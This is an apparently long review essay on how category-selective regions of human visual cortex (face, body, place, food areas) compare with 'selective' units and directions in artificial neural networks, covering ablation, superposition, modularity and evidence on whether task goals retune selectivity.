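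Later work suggests there are two kinds of food response and that grasping explains only one. *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, a conference abstract by Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), reports scans of people looking at faces, bodies, hands, food, tools, other manipulable objects, scenes and meaningless spiky shapes. The colour and arrangement of the foods and objects varied, to separate visual properties from action-related ones. One cluster of food-selective cortex lay on the outer side of the brain and partly overlapped with the cortex for tools and manipulable objects. The other lay closer to the brain's midline, between regions selective for faces and scenes. Visual clutter and, to a lesser extent, colour contributed to the response in this second cluster.

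The outer cluster fits behavioural relevance fairly well, while the inner one seems to fit general visual features better. But even the outer cluster matches action only partly. Cortinovis and colleagues found that hands and tools overlapped there, as earlier studies had, but hands and food did not. If the area represented anything to do with using the hands, food should have overlapped with both. The researchers suggest that tools and hands share information about the body part that performs the action, which pictures of food lack.

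Both clusters respond to food, so the category label "food" would not capture this difference between them. The researchers also compared the clusters with computer models that arrange visual features on a sheet, as the cortex does. The models organised food by its visual properties in a similar way but showed no organisation by action, as one would expect of systems that have learned from pictures and have never handled objects.

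### An expert on deer

Too narrow a set of pictures can mislead researchers about networks in the same way, but the mistake is easier to uncover in a network because researchers can show it as many pictures as they like. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) gives an example from a mixture-of-experts network, which contains several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each picture to only a few of them. An expert is much larger than a unit, but researchers label it in much the same way, usually by the categories of picture the router sends to it.

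Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts by contrastive learning on 100,000 small pictures without labels. In each network the router chose two experts per picture. They then compared two things that a label could describe:

1. the router's preference, meaning how strongly it favours a given expert for a given picture
2. the expert's own response, which they measured by sending every picture through every expert, whatever the router preferred, and recording the size of the output

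The first test used pictures from ten classes, such as trucks, birds and deer, and one expert responded most strongly to deer. The same expert was then tested on THINGS, which has about 26,000 pictures of 1,854 concepts. There it responded most to grainy pictures full of fine detail, whether or not they showed deer. The deer photographs in the first test had the same texture, and no other pictures in the ten classes had shown whether the expert was responding to the deer or to the texture.

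The router's preferences and the experts' responses could also suggest different labels. Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared the two using 66 visual and semantic dimensions from people's judgements of how similar objects are. In one network with four experts, the router's preference for one expert depended most on how closely an object was related to animals. The size of that expert's output depended most on fine-grained pattern, then on how repetitive or spiky the object was, and then on its relation to animals. Its routing would suggest calling it an animal expert, though its output might suggest a texture expert.

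The second label is far from complete, however. The dimensions accounted for about 53% of the variation in the router's preference for that expert, but only about 13% of the variation in the size of its output. The pictures an expert responded to most also didn't determine what information its output carried. A simple classifier could use any of the four experts' outputs to tell animate from inanimate things and, less accurately, to separate categories within each group. So an expert that responds most to grain may still help a later stage recognise a deer.

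In ten separately trained copies of each design, the experts consistently fell mainly into two groups, one favouring animals and other organic, irregular things, and the other favouring artificial and geometric ones. Wide sampling therefore removed a narrow label that came from a test with ten classes, but left a much coarser category-like distinction. The networks were small and had been trained on a fairly limited set of pictures, so larger ones might have developed more specific experts.

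### Thirty-five networks and nine regions

The deer expert shows that a label can be wrong about the network itself. Even a correctly labeled face unit could differ from the human face area. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested for such differences in 35 trained networks and reported the first results in a conference abstract in May 2026. They found selective units with a standard human localizer, then showed the networks 515 everyday photographs that eight people had also seen in a scanner. They compared the selective units' average response to each photograph with the matching brain region's response.

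Across nine brain regions, the median correlation between networks and people was 0.56, compared with 0.71 between pairs of people. For finer patterns, measured by which pairs of photographs evoked similar activity across the units or voxels, the correlation was 0.21 between networks and people and 0.47 between people.

The difference between 0.56 and 0.71 may look modest, but scanner noise makes it hard to interpret. Two people's measured responses would correlate imperfectly even if their brains worked identically. The full paper, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, followed in June and corrects for this:

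corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two systems, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are their reliabilities, meaning how consistent each system's responses are across repeated showings of the same pictures. A network always gives the same response to the same picture, so its reliability is 1. Suppose each person's reliability is 0.72. A correlation of 0.71 between two people becomes 0.71/0.72, or about 0.99. A correlation of 0.56 between a person and a network becomes 0.56/√0.72, or about 0.66. The correction widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.33 because the comparison between people contained noise from two brains rather than one.

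After correction, the median correlation between people was 0.98 for the fusiform face area, 0.99 for the extrastriate body area and 1.01 for the place area. Corrected values can slightly exceed 1 because the reliabilities are estimates. The network that performed best overall fell short of the agreement between people by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. For the finer patterns, it fell short by 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75.

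The selected regions respond to everyday photographs in nearly the same way from person to person, so measuring the face area in one person predicts its responses in another very well. This agreement is important because a localizer uses so few pictures that it might have grouped together voxels with little in common beyond passing the test. In that case, the regions' responses should have differed between people. The name "face area" therefore refers to something stable, even if "responds to faces" is an incomplete description of it.

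The networks' face units often matched the human face area less closely than the human body area did. This may be partly because people in everyday photographs usually have both a face and a body in view, which would make the two brain regions respond alike. But the networks processed the same photographs, and their face units still didn't match the face area as closely.

Dipani and Ratan Murty checked whether their own choices had caused the mismatch. It remained when they required stronger selectivity and when they used a second localizer, made from frames of colour videos. The second localizer did, however, select a very different set of units in the same networks. They also chose units without a localizer, taking for each voxel the one whose responses to a separate set of photographs best matched the voxel's. The typical network still fell short by 0.22 to 0.26, depending on the region.

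To find out where the differences lay, they looked for photographs that divided one person's brain from one network, a ResNet-50. They wrote down what those photographs seemed to have in common, then tested their guesses on new photographs, seven other people and ten other networks. Some guesses failed, including the idea that networks would treat human and animal bodies differently from the way the brain does. Three held up:

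| Photographs compared | Human region | Network units with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces and animal faces | The face area responds similarly to both | Face units respond much more to human faces |
| Bodies with limbs visible and with limbs covered | Clothing makes little difference to the body area | Body units depend heavily on visible limbs |
| Scenes with people and without them | The place area responds much less when people are present | Scene units show a weaker reduction |

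The face comparison agrees with the list of 720 concepts, where animals were close to the top. It also shows that the same label can describe different preferences. In many of these networks, "face units" would be more accurately called "human-face units", and "body units" might be responding partly to bare skin. Dipani and Ratan Murty suggest that the units rely too much on whatever features happened to distinguish the categories in the localizer.

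The place area's response fell when the photographs included people, whom many scene studies leave out. That fits a region that deals with the layout of a place better than one that treats pedestrians as useful information for finding a way through. But the volunteers were looking at photographs and weren't trying to get past anybody, so their responses don't show what the region would do with that goal. The response may also have fallen because the people drew attention away from the scene or covered part of it.

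### Semantic and visual dimensions

Van Dyck and Dobs found a more general difference when they applied their selectivity score to networks. The highest-scoring categories in the brain only moderately matched those in the networks. They then tried to predict the scores from the dimensions people use to judge how similar objects are. A few dimensions accounted for the scores in the brain, and most were semantic, describing what a thing is, such as an animal. The networks' scores required more dimensions, most of them visual, describing how a thing looks.

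This weakens the case for using networks as evidence that general features produce category selectivity in the brain. If a category stands out mostly for its appearance in a network and mostly for its meaning in the brain, the same outward preference may have arisen in different ways. Networks trained without labels would then show that general features can produce category selectivity, but not that they do so in people.

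Van Dyck and Dobs conclude that visual cortex prioritises categories of ecological importance, whereas the networks emphasise visually distinctive ones. The claim about visual cortex goes somewhat beyond the analysis. A semantic dimension reflects how people group objects, and people may group two animals together because they know both are animals. To show that importance explains the selectivity, researchers would need to measure how much each object matters to people and test whether that predicts selectivity better than its category does. Semantic and visual dimensions also partly overlap, because animals tend to look different from tools.

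### From the name of a region to the name of a unit

Dipani and Ratan Murty's results for the networks they tested count against three assumptions about a "face unit": that it responds to cats' faces, that a different localizer would also have found it, and that a second network would contain similar units. Readers who know about the fusiform face area may make these assumptions because they are likely to take the name to mean more than a preference for faces in one test.

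Agreement on category averages isn't enough to justify such assumptions. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared average responses to ten kinds of stimulus. Their object units matched the human region for objects about as well as their face units matched the face area, with a correlation of 0.89. The match for body units was positive but not statistically significant. These profiles contain only one number per category, so two systems could have identical profiles, averaging 3 for faces and 1 for everything else, even if one responded most to the faces that the other responded to least. This disagreement would show up in responses to the 515 separate photographs but not in the ten averages.

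Dipani and Ratan Murty recommend that anyone comparing units with a brain region use the kind of localizer neuroscientists use, and show that the conclusions hold with a different one. They also propose the comparisons in the table above as quick diagnostic tests. These seem like sensible minimum requirements. If a face unit responded equally to people and dogs, and two localizers both picked it out, there would be much better reason to give it the same name as the human face area, though it might still process faces differently.

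A network can contain the relevant information even if its selective units match a brain region poorly. When Dipani and Ratan Murty predicted a region's responses from a weighted combination of all the units in a layer, removing the category-selective units made little difference, while using only those units made the predictions substantially worse. They conclude that the selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the region. Whether the units count as unnecessary depends on the threshold for selectivity, because units that narrowly missed it stayed in the layer and could carry much the same information as those removed. But the worse predictions from selective units alone suggest that much of what the network has in common with the face area lies in units that wouldn't be labelled face-selective.

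## Whether a single unit is the right thing to label

The network may represent faces in combinations of units, which could explain why so much of its match with the human face area lies outside its face units. If so, a "face unit" is only the most noticeable member of a combination, and later layers might never use it on its own.

Suppose F is how strongly a picture suggests a face and S is how strongly it suggests a scene. One unit's activation is F + S and another's is F − S. For a portrait with F = 3 and S = 0, both units respond at 3. For a landscape with F = 0 and S = 3, the first responds at 3 and the second at −3 (some networks allow negative activations). A localizer would pass over the first unit and label the second a face unit. But both activations depend on S as well as F, and only their average equals F, because the S terms cancel.

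Researchers call a weighted combination like this a direction, because they treat the activations in a layer as coordinates in a space with one axis per unit. A combination of units is then a line at an angle to the axes. Deleting a direction can remove different information from deleting a unit. Setting the "face unit" to zero leaves an average of (F + S)/2, which is the same for the portrait and the landscape. Subtracting F from both units instead leaves activations of S and −S, so the network loses the information about faces and keeps the information about scenes.

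There are at least two reasons to expect functions to spread across units like this. First, each layer computes weighted sums of the units before it, so it can take F from two units as easily as from one. Second, a network may have to represent more concepts than it has units. It could do so by giving the concepts directions that are nearly at right angles, so that each interferes only slightly with the others. With this arrangement, called superposition, many units would respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that individual units are not a natural level at which people can understand a network.

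### Rotating a layer

If units had no special status, any other set of axes through the same space would be just as easy to label. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet trained on places. They applied a random rotation Q, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256 and preserves the distances between pictures. The rotation costs the network nothing, because later layers can undo it before doing their usual work:

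g(Qᵀ × Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

Here f(x) is the layer's response to picture x, and g is the rest of the network. Bau and colleagues then counted how many different concepts had a detector. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

This is good evidence that labels for units aren't arbitrary, since most of them disappear when the axes are rotated. A likely reason is that AlexNet sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit, which makes the unit axes different from other directions. But the comparison was only with random mixtures of units, and a carefully chosen mixture might match a concept better than any single unit does. The rotated network also classifies pictures exactly as well as before, so its accuracy doesn't depend on having units that people can name.

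### Deleting selective units

A unit that detects something should matter to the network's performance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether more selective units matter more. They used the ordinary selectivity index, where A is the mean response to a unit's preferred class and B is the mean response to all other classes. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's errors increased.

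In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Deleting highly selective units from a ResNet trained on ImageNet also did no more harm than deleting others.

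These results count against using selectivity as a measure of importance, but they don't show that selective units do nothing. If deleting a unit lowered accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by 50 percentage points and affected no other class, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but significantly lowered accuracy on some classes. Prince and colleagues' later experiments with groups of units fit this pattern. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for the classes the network had to name, and they say their results may not extend to units selective for features.

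### The butterfly unit

Whether a unit counts as a detector also depends on how researchers score it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, applied several measures to the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit looked like a monarch butterfly detector, with a selectivity index of 0.92. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 (98%) showed monarchs, far above the 75% that earlier researchers had required of an object detector.

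Other measures gave a much worse picture. The top 60 included only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs evoked no response at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, by maximising:

informedness = share of monarchs above the threshold + share of other pictures below it − 1

The unit scored 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. Yet about 99% of the pictures above that threshold weren't monarchs.

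Two of these figures understate how well the unit detects monarchs. Even a perfect detector could fit only 60 of the 1,241 monarchs into a top 60, and monarchs made up fewer than two in a thousand of the pictures. A threshold that caught 94% of the monarchs and 12% of the other pictures would score 0.82, but it would admit about 1,170 monarchs and 86,000 other pictures. If there were as many monarchs as other pictures, nearly nine in ten pictures above that threshold would be monarchs. The unit therefore carries a good deal of information about monarchs, but far too little to identify one in a large collection.

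Gale and colleagues' more informative result is that no unit came close to separating a class completely. For the best one, another monarch unit, only 8% of monarch pictures evoked a stronger response than every picture of anything else. They conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are more common in some classes than in others.

Gale and colleagues also examined three units that had the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in their networks, and none met the 75% standard. The two methods disagree partly because Network Dissection checks where in a picture the unit responds, while Gale and colleagues used one label per picture. A response to a bus in the background of a street photograph could therefore count as a success under Network Dissection and a failure under their method.

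### Three levels of separation

These early studies mostly tested units one at a time. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked whether two functions can be separate even when every unit takes part in both. They distinguish three levels:

- Unit level: each function has its own set of units.
- Orthogonal level: the functions become separate after a rotation of the axes, which keeps them at right angles.
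- Linear level: the functions become separate after a more general linear map, which can also stretch the space and tilt the axes towards one another. The researchers limit the stretching, and the map must be reversible so that it loses no information.

At each level, they learn a map that divides a layer's activity into three blocks of coordinates, one for function 1, one for function 2 and one for everything else. To test the division, they set one block to zero, convert the remainder back into ordinary unit activations and let the network continue. They look for a double dissociation, the standard evidence for separate functions in brain damage: removing the first block should impair only function 1, and removing the second should impair only function 2. Their index is:

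DDI = max[min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0]

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the accuracy losses on the intended functions, and c₁ and c₂ are the unintended losses on the other function. The index uses the smaller intended loss and the larger unintended loss, so a division can't score well by damaging only one function or by damaging both at once.

One of their experiments used recurrent networks, which carry their activity forward over time. A network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue for which to report. It answered correctly about 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the motion block, accuracy fell to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. When they removed the colour block, it fell to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The index is the smaller intended loss (0.314) minus the larger unintended loss (0.036), or about 0.28. Reaching this score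 required a general linear map, and divisions by units or by rotation scored close to zero.

The main experiment used networks that had learned 11 simple tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks that have little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks that used softplus with networks that used tanh. Both are activation functions, which turn a unit's summed input into its output. Softplus gives only positive outputs, while tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1.

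| Level of the division | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Both kinds of network performed all 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. In the tanh networks, testing only units would have shown no separation between the two tasks. A more thorough search for the best set of units raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08. However, the scores depend on how well each search worked. In the softplus networks, the learned linear map scored lower than the learned rotation, even though a rotation is a linear map and the best linear map must therefore score at least as high as the best rotation.

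Saha and colleagues give fairly good evidence that their learned maps don't succeed just because they are flexible enough to separate anything. In the motion and colour networks, these maps averaged 0.261 in the control experiments, while random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009 and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. One of the 11 tasks was the same comparison as another with an added delay, so the two shared most of their computation. The method failed to separate them, as it should have, and even the most favourable linear setting scored 0.000 in the tanh networks.

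Even a successful division was incomplete. Removing the motion and colour networks' third block, which should have held everything else, reduced accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points.

### Content and style, not faces and scenes

Saha and colleagues also tested image networks. They redrew each photograph in many artistic styles, then looked for separate blocks for content (what a picture shows and how it is laid out) and style (its texture, colours and rendering). Faces and scenes both belong to content, so this experiment doesn't test whether a network separates them.

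The evidence is also weaker than for the recurrent networks, because Saha and colleagues didn't test recognition after removing either block. They took each picture's 99 nearest neighbours within a block and counted how many had the same content or style. When the blocks consisted of units in Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely to share a style as neighbours in the content block. A rotation raised this ratio to 7.2 and a general linear map to 16.1. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.

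ResNets were the main exception. In ResNet-50, the network in which Lu and Wang counted face units, both ratios were still only about 1.17 after the general linear map. So a better set of axes does not always reveal separate functions in a vision network, and these results do not justify assuming that ResNet-50 has a clean face direction.

### The late-2026 case for single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on individual units too early. As part of the evidence, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the network with the unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, at the same size and on the same pictures but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's units were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the modified network's. Cammarata also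 trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had units for broader concepts, such as a single unit for many kinds of car, but these units didn't combine unrelated things.

On this account, the messy neurons in the original resulted mostly from poor learning in the deep layers and weak tools for examining them. Cammarata also withdraws a well-known example of superposition. In that example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron uses that combination.

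Cammarata presents this as an informal working hypothesis, and the striking figure comes from a redesigned network. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is one of the networks in which Gale and colleagues found poor "bus" units, and Cammarata agrees that its late layers were hard to interpret. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect clearer units in newer vision networks, but little reason to trust the labels on units in AlexNet or the original GoogLeNet.

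The rest of the recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author, but added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that individual facts are spread over many neurons, so a neuron with a clear function isn't necessarily the only one that performs it.

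Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from one language model's expert subnetworks, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction would therefore take a great many neurons, even if each had a clear label.

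None of the language-model studies tests a preference for faces or scenes, so they don't settle what "face unit" means in a vision network. But they suggest that it's useful to check what such a unit contributes to the network's answer. A unit that responds to faces, dolls and road signs might look like a mixture until researchers do this.

Cammarata may also disagree with Saha and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Cammarata asks whether someone can describe what a neuron does, while Saha and colleagues ask whether two functions use different neurons. A neuron could have the single, clear job of detecting curves and still help to recognise both faces and clocks. Deleting it would damage both functions, so unit-level modularity could be low even if every neuron were easy to describe.

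Directions can mislead researchers too. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how far the activity moved along it. So the label "face direction" would need as much testing as the label "face unit".

### What this means for a test of goals

A researcher who wants to know whether a goal changes a network's selectivity should therefore measure both units and directions. A goal could shift activity a long way along a direction without visibly changing many units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and a new instruction shifts each one towards its usual response to faces by a tenth of its standard deviation across pictures. Few of the units' labels would change. But if the units vary independently, activity along the direction that combines them shifts by 0.1 × √1,000, or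 about 3.2 standard deviations. Real units are correlated, so the shift would usually be smaller, but it could still change the network's answer.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a goal doubles the evidence for scenes in the two-unit example, the first unit's activation becomes F + 2S. The unit used to respond equally to the portrait and the landscape, but it now responds at 3 to the portrait and 6 to the landscape. Viewed alone, it seems to have retuned to prefer scenes. But the average of the two units is still F. The network has increased the gain in the scene direction and left the face direction unchanged.

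To tell these cases apart, researchers could fit the face and scene directions under one goal, then test them unchanged on new pictures under another. If the old face direction no longer separates faces from other pictures but a newly fitted one does, the direction that encodes faces has changed. Random directions and shuffled labels, like those Saha and colleagues used, would show how much of the apparent change comes from the fitting.

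They would also need to remove each direction and see whether the network's answers change. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction that explained about 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion evidence, and another that explained about 76% for colour. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

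## Whether goals change selectivity in the brain

A person, unlike ResNet-50, can look at the same photograph twice with different aims. Ritchie and colleagues' model seems to require that a new aim can change which images a patch of cortex prefers, whereas the category reading is compatible with a gain change, which scales the patch's responses without changing its preferences. Neuroscientists have compared tasks in this way for more than a decade, but their results partly conflict, and few studies have varied what people want to know about a face.

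### What a clean test needs

The pictures have to be the same in every task, because otherwise a change in the response may come from the pictures. The tasks should also be equally difficult, because people concentrate harder on a difficult task, and this alone can strengthen the response of visual cortex.

Gaze is harder to control. Someone judging a friend's mood looks at the friend's eyes, while someone who wants tea looks along the worktop, so the same photograph produces different images on their retinas. Researchers usually reduce this problem by asking people to keep their eyes on a central mark, but people can still shift their attention to another part of the picture.

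Even a well-controlled experiment can produce several kinds of change. Suppose a patch's average response is 3 to faces and 1 to kettles, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how a new task might change these responses.

| | Faces | Kettles | Standard deviation | d′ for faces against kettles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain change | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
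| Retuning | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Less scatter | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

Many studies report only how accurately a computer program can use brain activity to tell categories apart. Both the gain change and the reduced scatter would raise this accuracy, even though the patch's preference for faces stays the same. Higher accuracy is therefore a third kind of result, and it doesn't show retuning unless the researchers also find that the preferences have changed.

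### Six questions about the same objects

Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2014), in *Task context impacts visual object processing differentially across the cortex*, scanned 25 people as they looked at 48 pictures of butterflies, cows, dressers, flowers, motorcycles, roller skates, trees and vases. A word before each picture indicated which of six questions to answer. Three were about appearance: whether the outline was red or blue, which way the object tilted, and whether a cross in the middle had grown taller or wider. The other three were about the object itself: whether it was natural, whether it usually moved, and whether it would fit in an oven. Each picture was shown for half a second. People learned which button stood for which answer only some seconds later, so they couldn't plan a finger movement while looking at the picture.

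Harel and colleagues divided the recordings into two halves and compared the patterns of activity across the voxels of a region:

object information = mean correlation for the same object − mean correlation for different objects

They calculated object information once with both patterns from the same task and once with the patterns from two different tasks. Suppose that, within one task, two cow patterns correlate at 0.5 and a cow pattern and a vase pattern correlate at 0.2. The object information is the difference, 0.3. If the patterns for a cow judged for tilt and a cow judged for size correlate at only 0.3, and cow and vase patterns still correlate at 0.2, the object information across tasks is 0.1. The pattern for a cow then depends partly on the task. Multiplying every voxel's response by the same number doesn't change the correlations, so a uniform gain change can't explain such a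 drop.

In early visual cortex, the information was about the same within and across tasks. In a posterior part of the fusiform gyrus, it was clearly lower across tasks. But Harel and colleagues found no drop in the lateral occipital region, which they had located with the same comparison of objects and scrambled objects. So the drop doesn't occur throughout object-selective cortex.

The fusiform result is good evidence of more than uniform gain. The region's average response hardly differed across the six tasks, so a study that measured only averages would have missed the effect. Task difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, since reaction times measured outside the scanner didn't predict how strongly any region responded in each task.

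It is less clear whether the voxels' preferences changed. A task could have raised the gain in some voxels more than in others, which would change the pattern without making any voxel prefer a different object. The region still distinguished the objects across tasks, so the change of task left much of its code intact. None of the pictures showed a human face, and the researchers did not select the region for face preference.

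Other experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Bugatus, Weiner and Grill-Spector (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Task alters category representations in prefrontal but not high-level visual cortex*. A review, *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, concluded that most results show fairly limited changes with task in the part of visual cortex where category selectivity emerges. However, a null result can be uninformative. In *Adaptive coding in the human brain*, making a feature relevant had no detectable effect on how object-responsive cortex coded it, but the researchers couldn't detect the feature there whether or not it was relevant.

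The timing of these effects may help explain them. Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The Representational Dynamics of Task and Object Processing in Humans*, combined fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity by the millisecond. Task affected object processing late, mainly by enhancing the features relevant to the task, and had little effect on the overall pattern. McKee and colleagues (2014) also found weak, late effects of task on category selectivity in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. The delays could occur because visual cortex first represents an object in much the same way for any goal, and other areas then send back signals about what is relevant to the goal. This fits the view that visual cortex is mainly for recognition, though Ritchie and colleagues' proposal doesn't require goals to affect processing from the start.

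Evidence that the visual code adapts to the task is clearer at earlier stages of vision. Henderson and colleagues (2023) had people sort shapes by different rules, each with its own boundary between two groups. In the visual areas they studied, which map the visual field, responses to shapes on opposite sides of the current boundary became more distinct. The change was largest for shapes close to the boundary and was associated with more accurate sorting. A uniform gain change would instead have increased the differences between all the shapes. But the study used abstract shapes and examined areas that don't specialise in categories, so it doesn't show that the face or place area adapts in this way.

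### A response multiplied by a signal from parietal cortex

In *Bottom-up and top-down computations in word- and face-selective cortex*, Kay and Yeatman (2017) give the most explicit model of how a task affects a face region. They scanned nine people and measured responses in the fusiform face area and a word-selective area on the left side of the brain. The pictures showed faces, words, houses, polygons, checkerboards and noise, and some of the faces and words were very faint or partly scrambled. People saw identical sequences during three tasks: pressing a button when a tiny central dot turned red; reporting whether they saw a word, a face or neither; and noticing when a picture repeated. They kept their eyes on the dot throughout, and the pictures were only a few degrees wide.

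Both regions responded more strongly when people had to attend to the pictures. Kay and Yeatman subtracted the responses during the dot task from the responses during the other two and looked for a part of the brain whose activity tracked the difference. The best match was the intraparietal sulcus, a groove near the top and back of the brain that is involved in attention. Their model is:

response during a task = response during the dot task × (s × P + o)

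P is the response of the intraparietal sulcus to that picture in that task, and s and o are constants. The same two constants worked for both tasks. When P was close to zero, the multiplier was close to 1, so the region responded much as it did when people watched the dot.

P was larger for faint pictures, which people take longer to categorise, and this can reverse the order of responses. During the dot task, the word area responded 2.4 times as strongly to words at full contrast as to words at 3% contrast. We can call these responses 2.4 and 1, and set s and o to 1. If P is 0.1 for the full-contrast word and 2 for the faint one, the responses become 2.4 × 1.1 = 2.64 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the faint word evokes the stronger response. Kay and Yeatman observed such a reversal when people were looking for repeats.

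A reversal like this could occur just because the faint word required more effort, even if the region had not begun to respond to new features. It would usually count as retuning, so anyone who finds that a goal has changed the order of a region's responses needs to check whether the goal also changed which pictures were difficult.

The model fits a category view because multiplying the responses preserves the ratio between regions. If a face evokes 3 in the face area and 1 in the word area, a multiplier of 1.5 gives 4.5 and 1.5. The larger difference makes the face stand out more clearly from words, but the ratio is still 3 to 1. Kay and Yeatman concluded that the tasks amplified selectivity that visual cortex had already computed, without adding any. If that is generally true, a description of the face area's preferences doesn't need to mention the current goal.

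The evidence gives less support to a strict version of the category view. The tasks also amplified the face area's response to words and the word area's response to faces, and a model that enhanced only responses to the preferred category fitted the data less well. Kay and Yeatman took this as support for the idea that several regions share the processing of each image. Comparing each picture's edges with a template for faces or words also predicted the dot-task responses better than the picture's category alone, which gives the feature reading some support. But the template had to be re-estimated for a wider set of 92 pictures, and even then its accuracy was moderate at best.

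The parietal signal correlates with the amplification, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the cause. The three tasks were also narrow. Ritchie and colleagues expect selectivity to change when people take up goals that involve different kinds of natural behaviour, and spotting a repeated face is hardly a different kind of behaviour from saying that it is a face. The model accounts well for effort and attention, but we can't tell from it what would happen if people had to greet the person or get past them.

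*Task relevance differentially shapes ventral visual stream sensitivity* (2016) also found a change in response strength. The experiment used masking to stop people from consciously seeing faces. The fusiform gyrus responded more strongly to these faces when faces were relevant to the task, and its response was suppressed when they were irrelevant. People weren't aware of the faces, so they couldn't have chosen to look at them for longer. This is a real effect of relevance, but someone who thinks the region is for faces would also expect it to respond more when a person is interested in faces.

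### Searching a film for people or vehicles

Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Attention during natural vision warps semantic representation across the human brain*, found changes that are harder to describe as gain. Five participants watched an hour of film clips while keeping their eyes on one spot, searching for people in some runs and vehicles in others. According to Bilkent University's online viewer for the data, they watched the same trailers for both searches.

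The researchers labelled the clips with 935 categories of objects and actions, then modelled each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the categories on the screen. A voxel's tuning is its set of weights. Before fitting the weights, they rescaled each voxel's responses in each task to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If searching for people had multiplied all of a voxel's responses by 1.5, this step would have removed the change.

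When viewers searched films for people or vehicles, tuning changed significantly in about 60% of cortical voxels. In most of ventral temporal cortex, tuning shifted towards the category they were looking for, while the shifts in early visual areas were small. A model of simple visual properties, such as orientation and motion, explained much less of the change than the categories did. The shift also appeared in parts of the films without people or vehicles. During the search for people, the brain's patterns for animals and body parts became more like its pattern for people. During the search for vehicles, its patterns for tools, devices and structures became more like its pattern for vehicles.

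This is the best evidence here that a current goal can change what voxels in high-level visual cortex prefer. The films were the same, people kept their eyes still, and a uniform gain change can't explain the result. The result comes fairly close to what Ritchie and colleagues predict, though it doesn't show that a region such as the face area would ever stop responding most strongly to its preferred category.

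The neurons inside a voxel may keep their preferences even when the voxel's preference changes. Suppose a voxel contains some neurons that prefer people and others that prefer vehicles, and its total response to each category is 2. If searching for people doubles the output of the first group, the voxel responds at 4 to people and 2 to vehicles. It now prefers people, although no neuron's preference has changed. Çukur and colleagues point out that neurons tuned only to the targets can't explain the shifts in scenes without targets, but neurons that respond to both people and animals still could.

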